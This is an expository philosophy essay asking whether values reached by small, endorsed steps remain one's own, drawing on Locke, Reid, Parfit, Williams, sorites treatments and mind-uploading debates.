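# Personal Identity and Changed Values: Whether Values Reached by Small Endorsed Steps Remain One's Own

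## What it means for changed values to remain one's own

Philosophers who study personal identity try to explain what makes someone at one time the same person as someone at another, and why the answer should matter. Much of their literature concerns death, brain damage and imaginary machines, but the theory also bears on how most people's values change as they grow older. A person can go through many small changes, approving each one at the time, and end up with values they would have rejected at the start or lacked the concepts to understand. It is then unclear whether the later values are still that person's own. The same question arises for humanity, whose moral views have changed a great deal over the centuries and may keep changing, perhaps while people leave more of their decisions to AI systems.

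Ines, an invented example, is a strict pacifist at twenty and thinks that no cause justifies killing. At twenty-eight, after a year of relief work in a civil war, she decides that peacekeepers may shoot to protect a refugee camp. At thirty-seven she supports sending weapons to a country under invasion, and at forty-eight she defends striking first at an army massing on a border. At sixty she advises a defence ministry, regards war as one instrument of policy among others, and finds her early views childish. She thought about each change and approved of it by the values she held just before. Yet at twenty she would have been appalled by the person she is at sixty.

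### Identity, concern and authority

Whether the later values are "still hers" is really three questions. The first, about identity, is whether the woman of sixty is the same person as the woman of twenty. The second, about concern, is whether the younger woman has reason to care about the older one's future as people care about their own. The third, about authority, is whether the older woman's values have authority for the younger one, so that someone acting on them could claim to speak for her.

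The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity* distinguishes the questions of what makes someone the same person over time, what matters in survival, and which properties define someone as the person she is. The question of authority is close to the last of these but goes beyond it. A belief in military force may define Ines at sixty, and be entirely her own by then, without giving her any authority to speak for the person she was at twenty.

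The answers can differ. Identity is the easy part of Ines's case, since she has one body, one brain and one unbroken life. She would still owe money she had borrowed at twenty. The doubt is about authority. Suppose that at twenty she had put an inheritance in trust, with instructions to spend it at sixty in the cause of peace. At sixty she could spend it on missiles in good faith, but it would be hard to argue that she was doing what she had wanted at twenty.

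Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) gives an example of the opposite pattern. A machine scans a traveller on Earth and builds an exact replica of him on Mars. The scan damages the traveller's heart, leaving him a few days to live, and he spends some of that time talking to the replica over a video link. The replica is plainly someone else, since he feels nothing when the traveller pinches himself. Yet he loves the traveller's wife and children, has all the traveller's intentions, and can finish his book as well as he could. Parfit argues that dying with such a replica in place is about as good as ordinary survival. If that is right, the traveller has reason to care about what happens to someone who is not him, and the replica's values represent him far better than Ines's values at sixty represent her at twenty.

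These differences are easy to miss in everyday talk because "the same" has two senses. Things are numerically identical when they are one thing, and qualitatively identical when they are exactly alike. Two white billiard balls may be qualitatively identical, but they are not numerically identical. If someone paints one of them red, it is still numerically the same ball, though its qualities have changed. People often mix the two senses in one sentence. Shoemaker and Tobia (2018), in *Personal Identity*, give the example of Phineas Gage, an American railway foreman who survived an iron rod through the skull in 1848. As the story has it, his friends found him so coarse afterwards that they said he was "no longer Gage". The remark makes sense only if "he" still refers to the same man. Parfit allows, however, that on one view some qualitative changes are deep enough to destroy numerical identity,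 so that the resulting person is someone new. Whether a change of values could ever do this depends on what numerical identity consists in.

### From Locke's memory criterion to overlapping chains

In *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding*, John Locke approached identity by comparing a thing at one time with itself at another. He added his chapter on the subject to the second edition, in 1694, at the urging of William Molyneux, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Locke on Personal Identity*. For Locke, a person is a thinking being that can consider itself as itself at different times and places, and its identity reaches as far back as its consciousness does. Most readers have taken this to be a memory criterion, on which someone today is the same person as someone in the past if and only if she remembers that past person's experiences. Locke called "person" a forensic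 term, one that assigns actions and their merit, and he wanted to explain how reward and punishment on the Day of Judgment could be just.

Thomas Reid answered Locke in *Essays on the Intellectual Powers of Man* (1785) with the story of a brave officer. A schoolboy gets a beating for robbing an orchard. As a young officer he captures an enemy standard and still remembers the beating. As an old general he remembers capturing the standard but has forgotten the beating. By Locke's criterion, the officer is the boy and the general is the officer. Identity is transitive (if A is B and B is C, then A is C), so the general must be the boy. But the general has no memory of the beating, so by the same criterion he is not the boy. The criterion yields a contradiction because remembering, unlike identity, is not transitive.

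Reid concluded that memory is only evidence of identity. He held that the self is a simple immaterial substance, and that nothing more basic can explain its sameness over time (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Reid on Memory and Personal Identity*). Locke's later followers instead revised his memory criterion so that the general need not remember the boy's experiences directly. It is enough that the general remembers the officer's experiences and that the officer remembered the boy's. Parfit remarks that he could not remember putting on his shirt that morning, so a criterion that required direct memory would fail within a single day. But on each day over a twenty-year period, most adults remember some of what they experienced the day before, and these memories form an overlapping chain.

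A second repair answers Joseph Butler, an eighteenth-century bishop, who objected that memory presupposes identity, since a person can remember only her own experiences, and so cannot constitute it. Parfit, following Sydney Shoemaker, replaces memory with "quasi-memory". Someone quasi-remembers an experience if she seems to remember it, somebody had it, and the experience caused her apparent memory in the right kind of way. In Parfit's example, surgeons copy some of Paul's memory traces into Jane's brain. Jane has never been to Italy, but she now seems to remember lightning striking a church tower in Venice. She has an accurate quasi-memory of Paul's experience without being Paul. One such link is not enough for identity, so defenders of the theory must say how many are.

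### Connectedness, continuity and Relation R

Memory is only one of the links that can join a person at two times. Another holds between an intention and the later act that carries it out, and others hold whenever a belief, a desire or a trait of character persists. A value that someone keeps is a link of this kind. Parfit builds his definitions on such direct links:

- Psychological connectedness is "the holding of particular direct psychological connections". It can hold to any degree, from a single link to many thousands.
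- Connectedness is strong when there are enough direct connections. Parfit thinks that no precise definition of "enough" is plausible, but he counts it as enough if the number of connections over any day is at least half the number that hold, over every day, in the lives of nearly every actual person.
- Psychological continuity is "the holding of overlapping chains of strong connectedness".
- Relation R is psychological connectedness and/or continuity, with the right kind of cause.

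Continuity is transitive, but connectedness is not. If one chain of strong links runs from Monday's person to Tuesday's, and another from Tuesday's to Wednesday's, together they form a chain from Monday's person to Wednesday's. Connectedness depends on direct links, and a person may lose a few each day without regaining them, so strong connections from each day to the next do not guarantee a strong connection over a longer period.

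Suppose someone holds a hundred values and each month replaces one of the originals with a new one. At least ninety-nine values carry over from any day to the next. Half of the originals remain after fifty months, and none remain after a hundred months, a little over eight years. If her memories and other traits change no faster than most people's, her psychological connections from each day to the next stay strong, and she is fully continuous with the person she was, even though her connectedness in values has fallen to zero.

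Parfit considers connectedness more important than continuity, both in theory and in practice, although only continuity has the right logic to be a criterion of identity. Parfit (1973) had already distinguished the logic of identity, which is all-or-nothing, from its nature, which has degrees. His definition of connectedness has a limitation for questions about values because, as he states it, it only counts connections, so a lifelong horror of cruelty and a memory of yesterday's lunch count as one each. Two stages of a life could therefore be strongly connected through memory and habit while agreeing on nothing that either thinks important.

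Parfit's Psychological Criterion of identity adds two conditions to continuity: it must have the right kind of cause and must not branch. On the narrow version, the cause must be the normal one. Changes of character that a person makes deliberately, or that come naturally with age and experience, then preserve continuity of character even when they are radical, but radical, unwanted changes that someone else produces by tampering with the brain do not. This is the closest Parfit's definitions come to including the person's approval of the change. On the wide version any reliable cause is enough, and on the widest any cause is. Parfit also accepts any cause when he turns from identity to what matters. How a change came about then makes no difference in itself to concern, and could make a difference only to authority.

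The Psychological Criterion bans branching because of cases of fission. Suppose that surgeons transplant each half of someone's brain into a different body, and that both patients wake with her memories, intentions and character. She cannot be both, since they are two people, and nothing favours one over the other. So on the Psychological Criterion she has ceased to exist, although each patient has everything she might have wanted from survival. Parfit concludes that Relation R is what matters, rather than identity. David Lewis holds instead that two people shared the body all along and the operation separated them, which leaves room to hold that identity matters.

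If Relation R does ground concern, concern can come in degrees. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity and Ethics* (2005) explains that, on this view, a person may be justified in caring less about a much later self than about tomorrow's self, because connectedness with the later self is usually weaker. Parfit adds that harming that later self could still be wrong, as harming another person is. On this view, Ines at twenty has reason to care about Ines at sixty, though less than she cares about Ines at twenty-one.

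### Reductionism and the further fact

These definitions rest on a reductionist view of persons, which holds that a person's identity over time just consists in more particular facts about a brain and body and about a series of connected thoughts, experiences and acts. Parfit compares persons with nations. Most people already think that a nation exists, but not as something over and above its citizens living together in certain ways on its territory. He also describes a club that stops meeting. Years later, some of its members start a club with the same name and rules. If no rule settles whether it is the same club, the question has no answer, even for someone who knows everything that happened. Parfit calls such a question empty, and he thinks that questions about whether a person has survived can be empty too.

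Parfit's opponents hold that identity involves a further fact. In the best-known version of this view, each person is something, such as a soul, that exists separately from their brain, body and experiences. Parfit grants that evidence could have supported this, but no such evidence exists. If a Japanese woman seemed to remember life as a Bronze Age warrior, archaeologists found the bracelet she described where she said she had buried it, and such cases were common, people might have to conclude that something other than the brain carries memory.

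Others deny that souls exist but still believe in a further fact. Parfit thinks this position is indefensible, partly because of his Combined Spectrum, a range of imagined operations that lead by tiny steps from one person to a completely different one. Shoemaker and Tobia are more open to it and argue that Parfit conflated two distinctions. They say that nearly all present-day theorists reject separately existing selves, but that someone can do so and still hold that identity involves a fact beyond brains, bodies and mental events, such as a fact about how human beings are organized.

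The dispute matters more for how we should care about our own futures than for whether an ordinary person remains the same person. Ines at sixty is the same person as Ines at twenty if identity consists in the persistence of a soul (supposing she has kept hers), in psychological continuity, or in the life of a single organism, which is the view of philosophers who think people are essentially animals. None of these views requires her to have kept her values. But some philosophers doubt that we would have reason for special concern about our own futures if identity involved no further fact beyond physical and psychological continuity. Butler thought Locke's view left no such reason, and Richard Swinburne has likewise claimed that mere continuity has no value in itself. Parfit (1982) replies that even a believer in the further fact must give the continuities some weight, because someone who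 kept her identity but lost every connection of memory and intention could not act, plan or even think.

### Values and endorsement

A value is a lasting commitment about what is worth doing, having or being, and a person uses it to judge her desires as well as her options. A smoker who craves a cigarette but wishes she didn't has a desire that conflicts with her values. Value drift is any change in such commitments over time, whatever its cause.

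A person endorses a change of values when she understands the change and approves of it on reflection. Merely failing to resist it is not enough. In an endorsed step, she approves by the values she holds just before the change. Approval afterwards is much weaker evidence, because she is then judging by her new values, and successful indoctrination would produce the same approval. Whole-path endorsement requires more than a series of endorsed steps. She must also approve of the entire course, including its endpoint, by the values she held at the start. Ines's path fails this test, even though she endorsed every step.

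Some philosophers hold a narrative view of ownership, on which a trait belongs to a person if it fits into the story by which she makes sense of her life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on identity and ethics describes this view alongside Harry Frankfurt's early work on identification. Ines has such a story, with a reason for every change. But people can tell false stories about themselves, and critics reply that if only accurate stories count, the unity they describe must exist before anyone tells them. Another problem is that Ines tells her story at sixty. It may show that the values are hers now, which her twenty-year-old self need not dispute.

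Endorsement, like the general's memory, is not transitive. A woman may approve at twenty of the values she will hold at twenty-eight, and at twenty-eight of those she will hold at thirty-seven, but it does not follow that at twenty she would approve of those she will hold at thirty-seven. Philosophers had an independent reason to let a chain of memories stand in for the missing direct memory, because nearly everyone was already sure that the general was the boy, and a criterion that denied it had to be wrong. Nobody begins with a similar certainty that the woman of sixty speaks for the woman of twenty. Anyone who thinks that a chain of approvals passes that authority along therefore has to argue for it separately. Part of that argument concerns what a step must satisfy to count as endorsed, for which there are formal tests.

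## Spectrum arguments

A series of approved changes can seem to preserve the authority of a person's values because no single change looks large enough to end it. If Ines's values at thirty-seven were still her own, a slight revision a year later could hardly make them foreign to her, and the same seems true of every later revision. This is a spectrum argument, which relies on the small differences between neighboring cases in a range whose ends differ completely. The best-known spectrum arguments concern survival rather than values and go back to Bernard Williams's work on the fear of future pain.

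### Williams's six cases

*The Self and the Future* (Williams 1970) describes a machine that swaps the memories and character of two people, A and B, so that they seem to exchange bodies. Before the swap, the experimenter says he will give one of the resulting people $100,000 and torture the other, and he asks A to choose selfishly who gets which. It seems A should choose the money for the person in B's body, because that person will remember making the choice and be glad of it. This suggests that people go where their memories and character go.

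Williams then retells part of the story from the victim's point of view. Someone who has A in his power says that he will torture A tomorrow. He adds that he will first make A forget the warning, then make him forget everything else, and then give him false memories of another life. None of this would comfort A, because people can be in pain while suffering from amnesia or delusions. A would dread the mental changes as well as the torture. Yet these events are one half of the exchange that looked acceptable before.

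Williams sets out six cases to find out where A's fear might reasonably stop. In each one, A knows in advance what will happen, and the person in A's body is then tortured.

1. Surgeons erase all of A's memories.
2. They erase his memories and also change his character.
3. They change his character and give him false memories that fit nobody's life.
4. They give him a character and false memories that fit a real person, B.
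5. They get the same result by copying information from B's brain, and leave B as he was.
6. They do the same to A, and also give B the character and memories that A had.

A clearly has reason to fear the pain in the first case, and Williams cannot find a later point at which the reason disappears. It should not matter to A whether his false memories happen to match a real life, or whether they came from someone's brain. What happens to A is the same in the fifth and sixth cases. But the sixth case is the exchange of bodies, in which A had seemed to end up in B's body. Anyone who keeps to that verdict must say that the person in A's body is not A in the sixth case. That person is exactly the same in the fifth case, so he cannot be A there either, and A must have ceased to exist at some still earlier point.

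Williams suspects that the first story persuades people only because the experimenter arranged a neat swap. The experimenter could as easily have stopped at the fifth case, or made two people with A's character. If Williams had to choose selfishly in A's place, he would send the pain to B's body, though he calls this risky.

Williams chose pain because torture hurts whatever the victim believes, and this limits what his argument can show about values. Many other evils depend on a person's outlook. Someone terrified of heights has much less reason to dread standing on a mountain if he will have lost his fear by then. So Ines at twenty would have reason to dread agony at sixty, whatever she will then think about war, but it does not follow that the older woman's opinions about war have any authority for her. Williams also notes that people can dread a change in itself. Many are appalled by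 the prospect of contented madness, although they would not mind it once they were mad. Ines's horror at her future values is like this, and she cannot answer it by reflecting that she will be content with them at sixty.

### Parfit's three spectra

Parfit replaces Williams's few large changes with many small ones. In his Psychological Spectrum, a surgeon can flip any number of switches that affect a patient's brain. Each switch replaces a few of the patient's memories with ones that fit Napoleon's life, or makes his character slightly more like Napoleon's. The first changes of character would leave him more bad-tempered and no longer upset by the sight of people being killed. The surgeon flips no switches in the first case, one in the second, and all of them in the last. It is hard to believe that any one switch could determine whether the patient survives. He therefore seems to survive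 even in the last case, and if he does, the Psychological Criterion is false, because he no longer has any psychological connection with the person he was.

The Physical Spectrum applies the same reasoning against the view that survival depends on the continued existence of the brain and body. In a case near the start, scientists replace 1 per cent of the patient's cells with exact duplicates, and in the middle case they replace half. In the last case they destroy the whole body and build a replica out of new matter. The resulting person is psychologically just like the patient in every case. If survival required physical continuity, there would have to be a critical percentage at which the patient died. No experiment could find it, because everyone who woke up would believe that he was the patient. So survival does not seem to require physical continuity either.

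Someone could accept both results and say that either kind of continuity is enough. To test this hybrid view, Parfit varies both at once in the Combined Spectrum. The scientists replace his cells with ones modelled on those of the actress Greta Garbo at thirty. In an early case he wakes with eyes a little more like hers, some apparent memories of her life, and a new enjoyment of acting. Near the far end, only a few of his cells, habits and desires remain. In the last case the scientists destroy his brain and body and make a replica of Garbo that has no connection with him.

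### Responses to the Combined Spectrum

One response to a spectrum is to say that the patient survives in every case. Parfit thinks most people would find this the least implausible answer to the first two spectra, but it does not work for the Combined Spectrum, because the woman at the far end is plainly not the patient.

Another response is that there is a sharp boundary somewhere in the range, although nobody could find it. Parfit finds this very hard to believe, since the difference between life and death would then depend on a few cells and one slight psychological change. He grants that a sharp boundary would make sense if something like a soul carried each person's psychology. But in that case, as surgeons replaced more and more of a patient's brain, the patient should stay exactly the same up to some point and then change completely. What we know about the brain suggests that memory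 and character would instead change gradually.

Parfit therefore accepts that in the central cases it is neither true nor false that the resulting person is him. The question is empty, as it was for the club that stopped meeting, because someone who knew which cells and which psychological connections remained would already know everything about the case. Philosophers who dislike this result could stipulate a boundary. Parfit calls that the "tidy-minded" version of his view and points out that an arbitrary line has no significance, so it would be irrational to think the case just before the line as good as ordinary survival and the case just after it as bad as death.

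Williams had already considered the idea that some cases are undecidable, and he thought it would not help the person concerned. If A hears that one of five people will be hurt, he can fear that it will be him and hope that it won't, and events will settle the question. If it is undecidable whether the victim will be A, nothing will settle it, and A does not know whether he can imagine the pain as his own. Williams thinks a stipulated answer is even worse. Lawyers may have to award disputed property to someone, but A's fear cannot reasonably move from one body to another because other people have decided how to use his name. Parfit admits that his view seems incredible when people apply it to themselves, but he accepts it because he finds an undiscoverable sharp boundary even less plausible.

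Those who believe in a further fact can reply that Parfit begs the question when he asks what the difference between surviving and not surviving could consist in, if not the presence of a soul. In a doctoral thesis, Pollock (2020) points out that some of Parfit's opponents think identity is a brute fact, which consists in nothing else. On their view, replacing one more cell coincides with the patient's death but does not constitute it, so it does not matter how trivial the replacement is. *The Further Fact View of Personal Identity* (2001), another doctoral thesis, defends a sharp boundary in the Combined Spectrum. It compares cases in which nobody could tell who is who to the continuum hypothesis, a claim about infinite sets that mathematicians can neither prove nor disprove from the standard axioms.

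Roy Sorensen defends sharp boundaries with a different argument, which Pollock discusses. Sorensen argues that a trivial difference can have an enormous effect, since a single drop of rain could slow a rocket just enough to bring it back to Earth. Pollock answers that the crash is a further event, caused by the raindrop. Parfit's objection was about what survival consists in, and for a reductionist it consists only in the cells and psychological connections.

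Parfit has not refuted the brute-fact view, then, but its defenders have to accept a fact that nothing explains. If they also say that this fact always accompanies, for example, a continuously existing brain, they need a law linking the two, and nobody could confirm such a law. Pollock concludes that people could then never know whether anyone persists, and rejects the view for that reason. The Combined Spectrum is most persuasive to readers who already doubt that identity could be a brute fact.

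### The sorites paradox

Parfit's spectra resemble the sorites paradox, which historians usually credit to the Greek philosopher Eubulides (fourth century BC). A million grains of wheat make a heap, and taking one grain away cannot turn a heap into something else. Repeating this step enough times leads to the conclusion that a single grain makes a heap. The argument also works in reverse. One grain is not a heap, and adding one grain never makes a heap, so a million grains are not a heap. Both versions depend on the premise, called tolerance, that if a word applies to one member of the series, it also applies to the next.

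The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997) describes the main treatments. Epistemicists hold that "heap" has a sharp boundary at one particular grain, but that nobody can know which, because the boundary depends on how people use the word in ways too complex to work out. Supervaluationists hold that usage leaves the boundary unsettled, and they count a statement as true only if it is true on every acceptable way of making the word precise. Each of these ways puts the boundary at some grain, so it is true that some grain makes the difference, but this is not true of any particular grain. Both treatments reject the tolerance premise. More drastic responses deny that logic applies to vague words, or conclude that such words are incoherent. The argument does not establish that a single grain is a heap on any of these views.

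Pummer (2022), in *Sorites on What Matters*, argues that a blurred boundary is fairly easy to accept when having a property just consists in having enough of something. Other things being equal, a heap is just a collection with enough grains, so there seems to be no hidden truth about the middle cases. Consciousness seems different. It may be hard to say when a slow anaesthetic makes a patient unconscious, but at each moment it seems that there either is or is not something it is like to be the patient. Most people intuitively think identity is like consciousness, while Parfit thinks it is more like being a heap. Authority over values could in principle be like either.

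### A spectrum of values

Suppose surgeons could change Ines's values when she is twenty while leaving her body, memories and skills as they are. They have found a hundred matters on which she disagrees with Napoleon, such as whether glory is worth dying for, and a switch for each that gives her his view. They flip no switches in the first case, one in the second, two in the third, and so on up to all hundred in the last. Well before the last case, she would undergo what Hawkins (2019), in *Well-Being, the Self, and Radical Change*, calls radical change, in which several of a person's core values change or some deeper feature of her psychology does. Some combinations in the middle cases would be strange, such as a pacifist who longs for military glory, but people do hold conflicting values. If one switch would change too much at once, the surgeons could weaken a conviction by degrees.

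Values count as hers here if they have authority for her at twenty. The values she already has are hers. If the values produced by some number of switches would still be hers, it seems one more switch could not change that. It follows that Napoleon's values are hers.

This argument has the same form as the argument about heaps. The surgeons could prepare another set of switches that led to a hermit's values, and another that led to a slave trader's, because small steps can connect any two sets of values. If the lack of a boundary made the values at the far end hers, then every set of values that anyone could hold would be hers, even those that contradicted one another, and calling any values her own would be pointless. The argument also works in reverse. Napoleon's values are not hers, and restoring a single one of her old views could not make them hers, so even the values she has now are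 not hers. Since the same reasoning leads to both conclusions, it is no reason to believe either.

It would be just as wrong to infer from the blurred boundary that the two ends are alike. Pomona College's *Problems of Philosophy Fall 2023* (2023) illustrates this with colour. Some shades between red and orange are neither, but the ends of the range are still red and orange. Similarly, Ines's values and Napoleon's remain opposed even if nobody can say where hers stop.

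Indeterminate middle cases are easier to accept for values than for survival. Williams could make no sense of being partly the person in agony, but one person's values can partly represent another's. A voter may support a candidate who shares most of her opinions without wondering whether the candidate really speaks for her. If authority depended only on how far two people's values agree, someone who knew which sixty of Ines's hundred values had changed would know everything relevant, and it would be right to accept the lack of a sharp boundary, as we do with heaps.

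A sharp boundary is also less mysterious because Ines can draw one herself. Pummer observes that laws, desires and promises can create cutoffs. If someone wants at least a hundred grains of sand, the hundredth grain makes a large difference, but only in combination with that desire. Suppose the terms of Ines's trust bar anyone who accepts killing in war from spending the money. The switch that changes this conviction would then end the resulting person's claim to the money, even if the other ninety-nine values stayed the same. This boundary has a reason, unlike Parfit's tidy-minded line, because it follows from what she cares about most. The example also shows that counting switches is a poor way to measure change, since one switch may matter more to her than fifty others.

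A boundary would be much harder to explain if no one drew it and it did not reflect the importance of any particular value. Pummer calls it "hypersensitivity" when a slight difference of one kind makes, by itself, a radical difference of another kind. For example, a person would deserve hell rather than heaven because of one more mild obscenity.

### Alternative operations and slow change

The cases in Parfit's spectra are alternatives, not successive stages in one patient's gradual change. In each case, the surgeon starts with the same original person and flips some number of switches simultaneously. In Pummer's version of the Combined Spectrum, Derek walks into an operating room at 9:12, a scientist slides her finger across any number of a hundred switches, and someone walks out at 9:13. The case with fifty switches and the case with fifty-one are alternative versions of the same minute,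 so nobody goes through both.

Parfit relies on this distinction in discussing the Physical Spectrum. He says that a wooden ship can remain the same ship through fifty years of repairs that replace every piece of wood, because its physical continuity is never interrupted. A body could likewise survive the gradual replacement of all its matter. The last case of the Physical Spectrum also involves entirely new matter, but there the scientists destroy the old body before they build the new one. The distinction also applies to psychological change. The patient has no psychological continuity with the Napoleon-like person who results if the surgeon flips every switch at once, but would have it if the surgeon flipped one a month and the patient lived normally in between.

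Parfit's Combined Spectrum does not settle whether a person survives gradual change, because its cases are separate possible outcomes rather than stages in one life. Parfit found no sharp boundary between a person and a complete replacement, but he held that the person at the far end was someone else. Defenders of gradual change therefore cannot conclude from this argument alone that a slow enough change never replaces anyone. Even if turning Parfit into Garbo in a minute would end his life, it does not follow that a transformation lasting decades would do so, but defenders still have to explain why the slowness would make a difference.

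They have an explanation in the case of identity, because psychological continuity is transitive and they can rely on it without a tolerance premise. But not every relation that links neighbouring stages is transitive. *Personal Identity, Substantial Change, and the Significance of Becoming* discusses changes in which one thing ceases to exist and another comes into existence from its parts. If A becomes B in this sense and B then becomes C, A does not strictly become C, though people may loosely say that it does.

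Authority is harder to explain. In the spectrum of values, only Ines at twenty judges the results. She judges them by the values she holds at that age, whether they follow thirty switches or seventy, as she would have to do in giving whole-path endorsement. In an actual life, she judges each step by values that earlier steps have already changed.

Defenders might reply that each endorsed step is an improvement, not just a step that makes no difference. Parfit said something similar about a spectrum argument in population ethics, which leads from ten billion people with excellent lives, through ever larger and slightly worse-off populations, to a vast number of people whose lives are barely worth living. He denied that this was a sorites argument, because each population was supposed to be better than the one before. Pummer replies that the argument can be restated with a tolerance premise.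 Ines's case has the further problem that her shifting approvals do not belong to a single ranking, whereas Parfit's steps all use the relation "better than", which most people take to be transitive.

A more promising defence is that a life contains things that an operation leaves out. Ines spent a year doing relief work in a civil war before she changed her mind about peacekeepers, and she could have changed it back. A patient who wakes from the operation with her new opinion has learned nothing. But this defence depends on how Ines changed her mind and has little to do with the size of the steps. It would support a large, sudden change made for good reasons, but not a long series of tiny manipulations.

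## Gradual replacement

The belief that slow change preserves identity comes mostly from physical objects, whose parts people routinely replace. The standard example is the ship of Theseus. Plutarch reports that the Athenians kept the ship for centuries, replacing its planks as they rotted, and that philosophers disagreed about whether it remained the same ship. Most people would probably say that it did. In the seventeenth century, Thomas Hobbes made the case harder by supposing that someone saves the old planks and reassembles them in their original order. There are then two ships, one with an unbroken history and one with the original wood, and each has some claim to be Theseus's ship.

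Philosophers now ask the same question about brains. *Individual Identities* compares a boat returned to its owner with every plank replaced to a brain in which a computer chip takes over the work of each cell. The rebuilt boat will behave much like the original as long as the new planks are "suitably equivalent" to the old ones. This condition matters a great deal for values, though it is easy to overlook with planks.

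### From gradual to instant uploading

*Mind Uploading* (Chalmers, 2014) gives the best-known argument that someone could survive such a replacement. Uploading is the transfer of a mind from a brain to a computer. In gradual uploading, tiny robots enter the brain, and each attaches to a neuron and learns to simulate its behaviour. Once the simulation is good enough, the robot takes over the neuron's work and moves on to another, until no natural neurons are left.

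Chalmers first argues that the person would stay conscious. If consciousness disappeared suddenly, it would have to depend on a single neuron or something even smaller. If it faded, the person would see only in black and white but sincerely insist that they saw colours, because their brain would still work exactly as before. He finds it far more plausible that consciousness would remain intact.

He then imagines that a silicon circuit replaces 1 per cent of Dave's brain every month for a hundred months. The argument runs as follows:

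1. After each month's replacement, Dave is the same person as he was a month earlier.
2. Identity is transitive, so after a hundred months he is still the original Dave.
3. If he can survive a replacement that takes years, he can survive one that takes hours, minutes or seconds, since there seems to be no difference in principle.
4. Instant replacement is the limit of this series, so he can survive that too.

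Anyone who rejects the first step has to say that replacing 1 per cent of a brain can kill a person. Chalmers would then repeat the argument with smaller and smaller parts, until his opponent had to say that replacing one neuron could be fatal. The ordinary death of neurons might then be killing people without their knowing it. Chalmers admits that this is a sorites argument and that someone could reply that Dave survives only to a degree, and less each month. But that reply makes it hard to explain why the normal turnover of matter in our brains does not gradually kill us too. He adds that if Dave were awake throughout, he would have a single unbroken stream of consciousness, which Chalmers considers a very strong reason to think that Dave survives.

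Chalmers is much less sure of the fourth step. He is reasonably confident that gradual uploading is a form of survival, but he would hesitate before having his brain replaced all at once. Suppose that a machine uploads Dave without harming him. There are now two conscious beings, and it is natural to think that the one with Dave's body is Dave and the upload is someone else. It is then hard to see how destroying Dave's brain could turn the upload into Dave. Someone who accepts this can still believe that people survive gradual uploading if the partly replaced brains in between help to preserve identity.

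### Whether speed could make a difference

In one of Parfit's cases, a surgeon replaces a brain one hundredth at a time, removing each part and inserting a replica before moving on to the next. In another, the surgeon removes all the parts before inserting any replicas. The final brains are exactly alike, and Parfit found it hard to believe that the patient's survival could depend on whether the new parts had spent some time joined to the old ones.

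*The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading over Scan-and-Copy* (Wiley and Koene 2016) develops this doubt into a longer argument. In scan-and-copy uploading, technicians freeze a brain, slice and scan it, and build an artificial brain from the data. Many people think this would kill the original person, whereas gradual replacement would preserve her, even if the two methods produced atom-for-atom identical artificial brains. Wiley and Koene call this a fallacy. They connect the two methods through a third method, instantaneous replacement, in which artificial neurons settle beside the natural ones, learn what they do, and all take over at the flip of a switch.

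Scan-and-copy and instantaneous replacement both move the mind to another place, although only scan-and-copy seems to. An artificial neuron cannot occupy exactly the same space as the natural one, so each replacement involves a jump of some tens of microns. Over billions of neurons, these jumps add up to hundreds of kilometres or more. If a person can survive that, Wiley and Koene see no reason why moving a few metres across an operating room should kill her.

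Instantaneous replacement differs from gradual replacement only in speed, and even gradual replacement would be fast. Robots working around the clock would have to replace 10,000 neurons a second to finish in a hundred days, or a million a second to finish in one day. Anyone who thinks speed matters must either name a rate at which the patient suddenly dies or believe that intermediate rates produce a blend of the old person and a new one. Wiley and Koene find both options absurd because the final brain is always the same.

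Wiley and Koene deny that their argument is a sorites argument. Everyone agrees that a heap differs from a single grain, but the dispute here is about whether the two ends of the range differ at all. Until someone gives a reason to think they do, Wiley and Koene prefer the simpler theory that survival does not depend on speed. They also think that people would survive both procedures, but their argument shows at most that people would survive both or neither.

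Michael Otsuka's *Personal Identity, Substantial Change, and the Significance of Becoming* offers a reason to think the ends do differ. It distinguishes becoming someone else from being replaced by someone else. If surgeons transplant the two halves of a woman's brain into different bodies, she ceases to exist but becomes each of the patients, because a working part of her brain lives on in each. If a machine vaporizes her and builds replicas from new matter, no part of her persists, and the replicas merely replace her. Otsuka thinks she should dread the torture of either patient as she would her own, but not the torture of a replica. If she heard that a replica would spend an evening with a film star she had always wanted to meet, she would feel envy rather than anticipation.

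Otsuka does not discuss neuron replacement, but the distinction conflicts with one of Wiley and Koene's premises, that instantaneous and gradual replacement are equivalent. They infer this from the fact that both methods produce the same brain, but on Otsuka's view, how that brain came about is crucial. When all the neurons change at once, nothing of the old brain survives to become part of the new one, while in gradual replacement almost all of it survives each step. After a hundred months of gradual replacement, though, no original part remains. This does not matter if Dave has persisted throughout, since a thing can outlast its parts. But if he has turned into someone else several times, it is less clear that he should care about the person at the end, and Otsuka largely leaves that question open.

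We still need to explain how speed alone could matter. In *Selective Optimism about Mind-Uploading*, Weber begins with ordinary objects. A car remains the same car if mechanics change a few parts at each service, but if they throw every part away in one day and build the same model from new ones, the owner has a new car. According to Weber, speed is only a sign of what matters, which is immanent causation, where a thing's earlier states cause its later ones. A new part belongs to the thing, and contributes to this kind of causation, only after it has worked alongside the old parts for a while.

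Weber illustrates this with an object that has a hundred parts, in which a new part takes three units of time to be incorporated and count as old. If mechanics replace one part per unit, 97 parts are old after ten units. The number falls to 85 if they replace five per unit, and to 70 if they replace ten. If they replace thirty-four per unit, no old parts are left after three units, and if they replace all the parts instantly, the object has no old parts immediately afterward.

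This is a good answer to the charge of fallacy because it explains what slowness contributes. It does not show that gradual uploading works, and Weber accepts that some cases in the range will be borderline cases of survival. It also won't persuade people who think psychological continuity is enough for survival, whatever its cause, since they have no reason to care whether an artificial neuron has had time to settle in.

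### Weir's dilemma

Even if people could survive such procedures, they would need a reason to want to. Weir (2024), in *The Personal Identity Dilemma for Transhumanism*, argues that transhumanists cannot explain both why radical enhancement is desirable and why it is possible. Transhumanists hope to escape ageing and death by becoming vastly more capable "posthumans", and they usually say this is desirable because they themselves would live to enjoy it. Weir follows Parfit in thinking that such a strong interest in one's own survival makes sense only if identity is a further fact. But to explain how a person could become posthuman, transhumanists usually adopt the reductionist view that identity consists in patterns of memory, character and so on, which a machine could preserve. This view is incompatible with identity being a further fact.

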